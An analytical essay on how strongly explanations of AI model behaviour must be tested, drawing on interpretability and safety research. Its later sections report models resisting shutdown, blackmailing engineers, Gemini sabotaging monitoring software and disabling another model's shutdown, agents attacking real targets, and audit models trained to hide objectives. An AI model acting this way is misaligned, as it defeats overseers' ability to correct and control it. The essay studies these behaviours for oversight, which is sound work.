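The certified circuits were also smaller, using 34% of the network's channels on ImageNet, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. On three language tasks with changed prompts, certified circuits in GPT-2 small scored 100%, 91% and 100%, while ordinary circuits scored 99%, 85% and 100%. When the team repeated the search on the unusual images, the new certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than the new ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely for both kinds.

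These accuracies are weak evidence that the circuits explain the network. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right about 94% of the images and the full network about 7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87%. A faithful explanation of the network's decisions would have to reproduce its mistakes. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on all five collections, even though a constant answer is not an invariant relation. The proof about dataset edits still holds, but it shows that the search is repeatable, not that the circuits explain the network.

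### Predicting success on new variants

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that an explanation can still hold when conditions change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, which Geiger and colleagues cite, they asked whether knowing the algorithm a model uses on familiar questions helps predict when it will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B on five tasks, one of which was to judge whether a price lies between two others.

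Their best method takes the value of the internal variable that the algorithm uses from the model's run on a new question and inserts it into runs on older questions that the model answered correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right. The usual alternative relies on the probability the model gave to its own answer. The table compares the two methods by the chance that each ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

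| Change to the task | Internal variable | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in a different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Different examples in a factual prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 |
| Longer prompts in an instruction task | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The method ranked first on eight of ten such changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier approaches. It did less well where researchers knew only part of the mechanism, such as multiple-choice questions that mixed law with algebra. It also needed help reading the model's answers, and a simpler version that looked only at the first few tokens of the output scored 0.624 on the currency change, no better than the model's own probability.

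The experiment can predict whether an answer is right, but not what a wrong answer will be. Researchers can still use it to detect that an explanation no longer holds, without knowing beforehand where its limit is. Geiger and colleagues expect this to work only if the alignment map picks out states that the network itself uses, since otherwise there is no reason to expect a price in lira to end up in the same variable as one in dollars.

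Huang and colleagues also found variables in early layers that passed interchange interventions but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily in either case. For example, on the input (1, 0, 300, 0), the same-or-different network's first layer is correct but its answer is wrong.

### Average and worst-case scores

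Which of two explanations ranks higher can depend on how one combines results from different conditions. In a hypothetical example, explanation A correctly predicts a model's behaviour in 99% of cases like those in the test and 60% of other cases. For explanation B, the figures are 90% and 88%.

| Share of cases like the test | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 95.1% | 89.8% |
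| 50% | 79.5% | 89% |

A has the better average when more than about 76% of cases resemble the test. B has the better worst case, 88% compared with A's 60%, whatever the mixture of cases. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a similar trade-off in science, where a simple formula fitted to one field may predict the heights of plants in that field more accurately than a physiological theory that holds in many more conditions.

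Two causal relations can also have the same average strength but differ in stability. Blanchard and his co-authors compare two such relations, one that holds in every part of a population and one that holds strongly in some parts and not at all in others. They cite evidence that people prefer explanations based on the first.

A worst-case score needs a stated set of conditions, because even the algorithm for the same-or-different network scores zero if the set includes all possible inputs. Most earlier methods for learning an abstraction assume one fixed environment, meaning one distribution of background factors, while the strictest definition requires an abstraction to hold in every environment. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) require it to hold throughout an explicitly chosen set of environments. Their method looks for the map that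 minimizes error in the worst environment near the observed one. Within each environment, however, it still averages over interventions, so a rare intervention that breaks the abstraction may barely affect the score. The method is designed for causal models with additive noise, so it would need further work before researchers could use it on language models.

### One decision on one input

A doctor asking about a single X-ray may reasonably wonder why an explanation should hold when conditions change. The network and the image are fixed, and the explanation only has to be right about them.

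This objection is mostly correct. Blanchard and his co-authors note that the causal generalisation Woodward's account requires has to hold in the actual circumstances but may fail everywhere else. Pressing the pedal explains why this car accelerated, even though it would do nothing in a car with a disconnected pedal. If swapping the marker would have changed the label on this X-ray, the marker helps to explain the label, even if markers don't affect the network's labels for images from another hospital.

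Explaining a single decision requires some invariance, but very little. Recording that the marker was present and the label was positive is not enough, because it doesn't show that the relationship holds under any testing intervention. A researcher can perform one by changing the marker in the same image and rerunning the network, without collecting any other X-rays.

Testing across many inputs can mislead when the goal is to explain a single decision. The effect of a connection varies so much between prompts that a circuit found by averaging over a dataset may leave out a connection that determined that decision. A researcher who wants to explain one output should measure effects on that output. Other inputs are needed when the explanation includes a general description, such as "any marker from that hospital", or when the doctor intends to apply it to the next patient.

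### When invariance and proportionality conflict

A network's equations hold whatever values a researcher gives their variables. If range of invariance were the only standard, a complete list of these equations would be the deepest explanation of every decision, even though it would include needless detail that proportionality excludes.

The two requirements also conflict in smaller cases. For inputs of 0 and 1, "both pairs differ" is a proportional explanation of the same-or-different network's "yes". The ratio rule covers far more inputs, but it includes sizes, which never affect the answer in this range. Stating the range removes the conflict, because if it includes all numbers, sizes do matter and the ratio rule is also proportional.

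It is harder to decide whether an explanation should mention conditions that never varied in the test. If every question was in English, the language made no difference to which ones the medicine model declined, so proportionality is a reason to leave it out. But the explanation fails in Welsh, so guidance is a reason to mention it. The explanation can satisfy both by giving the language as part of its range, not as part of the cause: "the model declined because the medicine was controlled, and this holds for questions in English".

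Nobody can list every condition in this way, and preferring stable explanations doesn't settle which ones to include. Blanchard and his colleagues point out that causes close to an effect tend to have more stable relations with it. Pregnancy can cause a blockage in the lungs by causing blood clots, but clots also have other causes, so "clots cause blockages" holds in more circumstances than "pregnancy causes blockages". In a classifier, the closest cause is the final score, and "the positive label had the highest score" is correct for every X-ray labelled positive, from any hospital. The doctor learns more from the less stable explanation that cites the marker, provided it comes with the conditions most likely to change, such as which hospital took the image.

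## Which standard oversight needs

A doctor can rely on an explanation that holds for one X-ray, as long as she applies it only to that X-ray. People who supervise AI systems usually want more. They use explanations of a model's behaviour in at least four ways:

- to diagnose an incident, by judging whether it reveals a lasting disposition or a passing fault
- to predict what the model will do in situations that nobody has tested
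- to choose a correction, such as a change to the training data or the instructions
- to give reasons to a person whom a decision affects

Giving reasons for one decision may require little evidence beyond that decision. The case for stronger standards in the other uses has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Diagnosis, prediction and correction rely on claims about cases other than the observed one.
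2. Tests on the observed case do not establish such claims.
3. Therefore, these uses require evidence that an explanation is proportional and invariant.

### Testing the argument

Premise 1 is true of prediction by definition, but less obviously true of diagnosis. In two incidents, Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during tests of their hacking skills. According to *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, the agents sometimes seemed to think the targets were simulated or part of the test. Anthropic described the incidents it had reported as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The essay argues that a mistaken belief doesn't excuse a model that tends to form such beliefs against strong evidence and would do more harm by acting on them elsewhere. The two sides could agree on why the agents attacked these targets and still disagree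 about the diagnosis, which depends on what the agents would do with clearer evidence or higher stakes.

Correction is a partial exception. Someone who wants to block one known trick can test the correction on that trick alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) accept direct training for such narrow problems, including specific jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). But a correction for blackmail has to work in scenarios nobody has written yet.

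Premise 2 has exceptions too. Suppose that changing an activation would have made a model refuse one prompt. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show what the change would do on other prompts, unless one also has a causal model of how the output depends on the activations. The same-or-different network was small enough that one could work out its answer to every input from its equations, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Background knowledge can also help. An engineer who breaks one bolt learns about the whole batch because she already knows that the bolts are alike. But that knowledge is itself evidence of invariance, and she didn't get it by breaking the bolt.

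Prediction sometimes requires no explanation. If a model will handle the same kinds of requests next month as this month, its error rate on a random sample of this month's requests is enough to predict next month's error rate. An explanation becomes useful when the new cases will differ from the tested ones or when someone has to change the model. Even then, the evidence of proportionality and invariance has to cover only the cases in which people will rely on the explanation.

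### Resistance to shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have been unsure which instruction mattered more, since the user had also asked them to finish the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind compared these explanations in 2025, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so even looking around first counted as a failure.

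| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Told the model beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told it that allowing a shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told it that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| Kept the original instructions but requested the shutdown after the maths was finished | 100% |

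Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every run under the last three conditions.

These interventions show that the conflict between instructions affected the models' behavior. The last row is the strongest evidence against self-preservation, because the models complied even though no order had top priority. An order with top priority could outweigh a drive to survive without removing it, so perfect compliance with such an order fits either explanation.

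The explanation that the instructions were ambiguous may still be too specific. The results also fit a broader explanation, that these models remove obstacles to a task, including their own shutdown, unless someone clearly forbids it. Clearer wording about shutdown solves the problem if the narrow explanation is right, but if the broader one is right, a model with clear orders about shutdown might still disable a permission check that blocks its work. The researchers varied the wording, the stakes and the timing, but not the kind of obstacle, so their results can't show which explanation is proportional.

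Schlatter's experiment also provides evidence about how far the explanation extends. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to shutdown to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Without the instruction to comply, all three models resisted in most runs, so Thorstad's conclusion that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 is true only when the prompt tells models to comply.

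The effect of threatening a model with replacement also varies by task. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a task in which Gemini models summarised a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace them. When an automated investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, sabotage fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. Adding a similar threat to the maths task had changed nothing, perhaps because the instruction about shutdown already had priority there.

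Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model it had a history of positive interactions with. Their prompts did not stress completing a task, so a conflict between instructions doesn't obviously explain this result either.

Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions about catastrophic situations from a single study of a single task. The warning applies equally to reassuring conclusions. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs of a prompt, its true failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The runs don't put a limit on its failure rate for other prompts.

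### Evaluation awareness

Language models can often recognise that someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness is a background condition that may be present in every test and absent in ordinary use. If a model refuses harmful requests only when it recognises a test, the explanation "it refused because the request was harmful" will predict its behaviour in tests but not in ordinary use.

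Developers suppress a model's awareness of being evaluated to try to find out whether that awareness improves its behaviour. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* appears alongside a comparison of Anthropic's results for two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In ordinary audits, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less, at about 8% compared with 12%. When Anthropic altered the models' activations to suppress evaluation awareness, the highest rates were 17.5% for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.5, so the newer model's advantage almost disappeared. The alteration may have changed more than awareness, so these results don't establish that the models had behaved better because they recognised the tests.

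Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that changing neuron activations can reduce how often a model's reasoning mentions a test. They looked for neurons whose activations differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from the other sentences. Across their main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs mentioned a test without the intervention, and at most 1.4% did with it.

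In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs that did not mention a test. The text about tests accounted for only 4% to 10% of the decrease. Similarly, *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that adding or removing such text had very little effect on the answers of eight models.

To find out whether their intervention affected refusal directly, Feng and colleagues used a direction in the activations that is linked to refusal. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and let r be a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction. They replaced Δ with

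Δ − (Δ·r)r

which leaves the output along r as it was and keeps the rest of the change. For example, if Δ = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then Δ·r = 3 and the new change is (0, 4). This version still suppressed mentions of tests, but it restored about half of the lost refusals.

About half of the effect therefore came from disturbing refusal itself. This breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention must change the effect only through the supposed cause. If the shares can be added, about 40% of the effect remains, and part of that may come from awareness the model never put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that how clearly a model represents a test internally doesn't necessarily predict whether it mentions the test or how strongly its outputs reflect it.

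"Evaluation awareness" may also be too general a cause. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* sorted runs by how Gemini's reasoning described the situation. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation. In all of these cases the reasoning identified the scenario as artificial, so a single variable for that recognition would combine states associated with opposite changes in behaviour.

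Google DeepMind acknowledges that sorting runs in this way provides no direct causal evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) provides such evidence for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing the model's activations towards "evaluation" made it less safe, and pushing them towards "deployment" made it safer. The success rate of harmful prompts shifted by 7.5 percentage points, while pushing the activations in random directions had no such effect. People usually fear the opposite, that models behave well only in tests.

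The choice of contrast also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a special marker in settings that resemble an evaluation. A note that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero, but a note that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also evaluate deployed models. Researchers who want to know whether test results will carry over to deployment therefore have to decide which difference between the two they are asking about.

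The intervention on QwQ-32B supports the claim that a set of neurons affects both refusal and mentions of tests. None of this evidence yet supports the broader claim that models refuse because they recognise a test.

### Auditing models with a planted disposition

Researchers can check a diagnosis against the truth if they plant the disposition themselves. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an audit on a model trained with a hidden objective. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

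The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did less well, and one that pushed the activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

An auditor can therefore identify a disposition without knowing its mechanism. The standard here was a correct general description of the behaviour, which is what diagnosis requires. But the scoring was lenient, because the agent lost no credit for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. A supervisor without the answer key would have to test all ten guesses on new cases to find out which was right.

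The success rates also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared when the model had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these models best resembles one that acquires a harmful disposition by accident, so the 58% is not a forecast for real audits.

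### Choosing a correction

Kutasov and colleagues wanted Claude to pass tests in which a model with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
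| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, increased to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two corrections do equally well on these tests. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice data produced the best overall result on an older version of those audits, even though the user faced the dilemma in that data and the model only gave advice.

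One explanation of the failures was that Claude hadn't learned how to act in scenarios like these. Anyone who accepted it would have chosen the less useful correction. The explanation was too specific, and the tests couldn't reveal this because they contained only scenarios of that type. The training also made the tests less useful for detecting remaining misbehaviour. The success of the advice data supports a broader explanation, that Claude hadn't learned the reasons for behaving well. The quality of the reasoning mattered too, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution for it.

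Kutasov and colleagues asked a separate question, how Claude came to misbehave, and considered three answers: its behavioural training had rewarded such conduct, it had generalised badly from other training, or its safety training had left gaps, so that it fell back on what it had learned from the internet and fiction. They favour the third answer. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, and training on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

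The evidence for this origin is weaker than the evidence for the correction. Good stories might reduce the blackmail whatever its cause, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The team also argues that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But the experiment used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence on whether training for other abilities had caused the problem. A developer can adopt the correction without settling this, because the correction only has to change the model's behaviour in new cases. The origin matters more for the next model, since the same cause could act again.

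### Reasons for one person

When a US lender rejects a credit application, federal law requires a notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues explain that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

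Such a notice is only about one applicant, so tests on that person's application can support it. The tests still need a suitable comparison. The official interpretation gives the example of comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo illustrated their method with a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison near the passing mark because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval.

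Deciding which reasons are the "principal" ones is harder. The Wells Fargo method divides the difference between two applicants' risk scores among the factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

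| Factor | Share of the difference | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries, although improving either of the other factors would help more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone also fails when the outcome is overdetermined. For example, if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, improving only one would not remove the penalty, so neither would appear on the list.

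Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. It seems best to base it on what the applicant can do with the notice. That favours the right-hand column here, and naming both factors together in the either-or case. Proportionality and invariance matter little for this choice, except that advice about a future application assumes the lender will keep the same model.

The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination, but a single accurate notice helps less with that. The lender whose model secretly sorts people into groups might be able to list only income and savings, because it doesn't have to explain how they affected the decision. A regulator who suspects such a model needs to find out how it tends to decide across applicants, which takes evidence from many applications or from inside the model.

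### Judging explanations by their results

Some researchers would drop these standards and ask only whether an explanation helps people achieve a measurable goal, such as finding hidden behaviours or reducing blackmail. Joshi and colleagues discuss this approach under the name pragmatic interpretability. There are good reasons for this approach. In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can address failures that behavioural tests miss. In AuditBench, the agent failed to use accurate evidence that some tools produced, and the most successful tools did not use the model's internals.

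The approach still has to specify which results count. Training on scenarios like the tests succeeded on the tests but failed on the audits. AuditBench's best tool worked well on some kinds of model and added little on others. To know whether a practical success will carry over, we need either an explanation of why it occurred or results from sufficiently different cases, which are evidence of invariance. The objection is therefore a good reason not to insist on a mechanism, but it doesn't justify relying on a single test.

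### Unattainable standards and rare triggers

Nobody can test a model in every possible situation. Kutasov and colleagues concede that they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action that their evaluations don't detect. If oversight required explanations that hold in every situation, no explanation would qualify. But invariance comes in degrees, so a supervisor can rely on an explanation within the range that the evidence covers and treat the model as unexplained outside it. If she can't get even that evidence, she may still have to act, but she shouldn't describe the explanation as established.

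A preference for general causes brings a different danger. Suppose a model sabotages 10 of 10,000 tasks, and all ten are among the 20 tasks that contain a certain phrase. "The model does what users ask" is simple, general and right about 99.9% of the tasks, but the model sabotages half of the tasks that contain the phrase. Strictly applied, proportionality requires mentioning the phrase, because it changes the outcome. The danger arises because researchers accept small errors in exchange for a simpler explanation, and averaging over tasks counts a harmful error the same as a harmless one.

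Real triggers can be nearly as narrow. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* also reports tests in Google's own safety code, where a model had a chance to weaken the software that monitors it. Without a prompt that gave the models a hidden goal, researchers saw scheming only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and only with two of ten prompts that encouraged it to act independently. In a discussion published with the study, one commenter argues that extreme sensitivity to particular phrases is effectively a form of misalignment, since people won't manage to avoid every such phrase. That seems right. Because users choose the wording, it is not reassuring to learn that only the wording triggered the scheming, even though a trigger needs a different correction from a persistent drive.

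### Warnings and assurances

A warning needs less evidence than an assurance. One reproducible case is enough to show that a model will sabotage its monitor in some situation, while an assurance that it won't has to cover every situation in the stated range. Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction about suppressing a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. If a model that behaved perfectly misbehaves after the suppression, the result is worth reporting, even though the suppression itself may have caused the misbehavior. Good behavior after the suppression from a model that previously misbehaved is only weak evidence that it is aligned.

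A warning can also justify action before anyone has established the explanation behind it. Suppose delaying a release would do 1 unit of harm and might prevent 50. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of preventing the larger harm is above 1/50, or 2%. A supervisor who puts that probability at 10%, because she can't exclude self-preservation as the cause of an incident, has good reason to delay the release but not to report that the model was trying to preserve itself.

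But precautions have drawbacks. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. He adds that knowing the source and extent of the resistance to shutdown would help people decide whether the tax is worth accepting. If the delay caused a loss of 10 units instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the same 10% estimate would no longer justify the delay. The supervisor should therefore report her estimate along with her decision, so that people who would lose more or less from a delay can make their own decisions.
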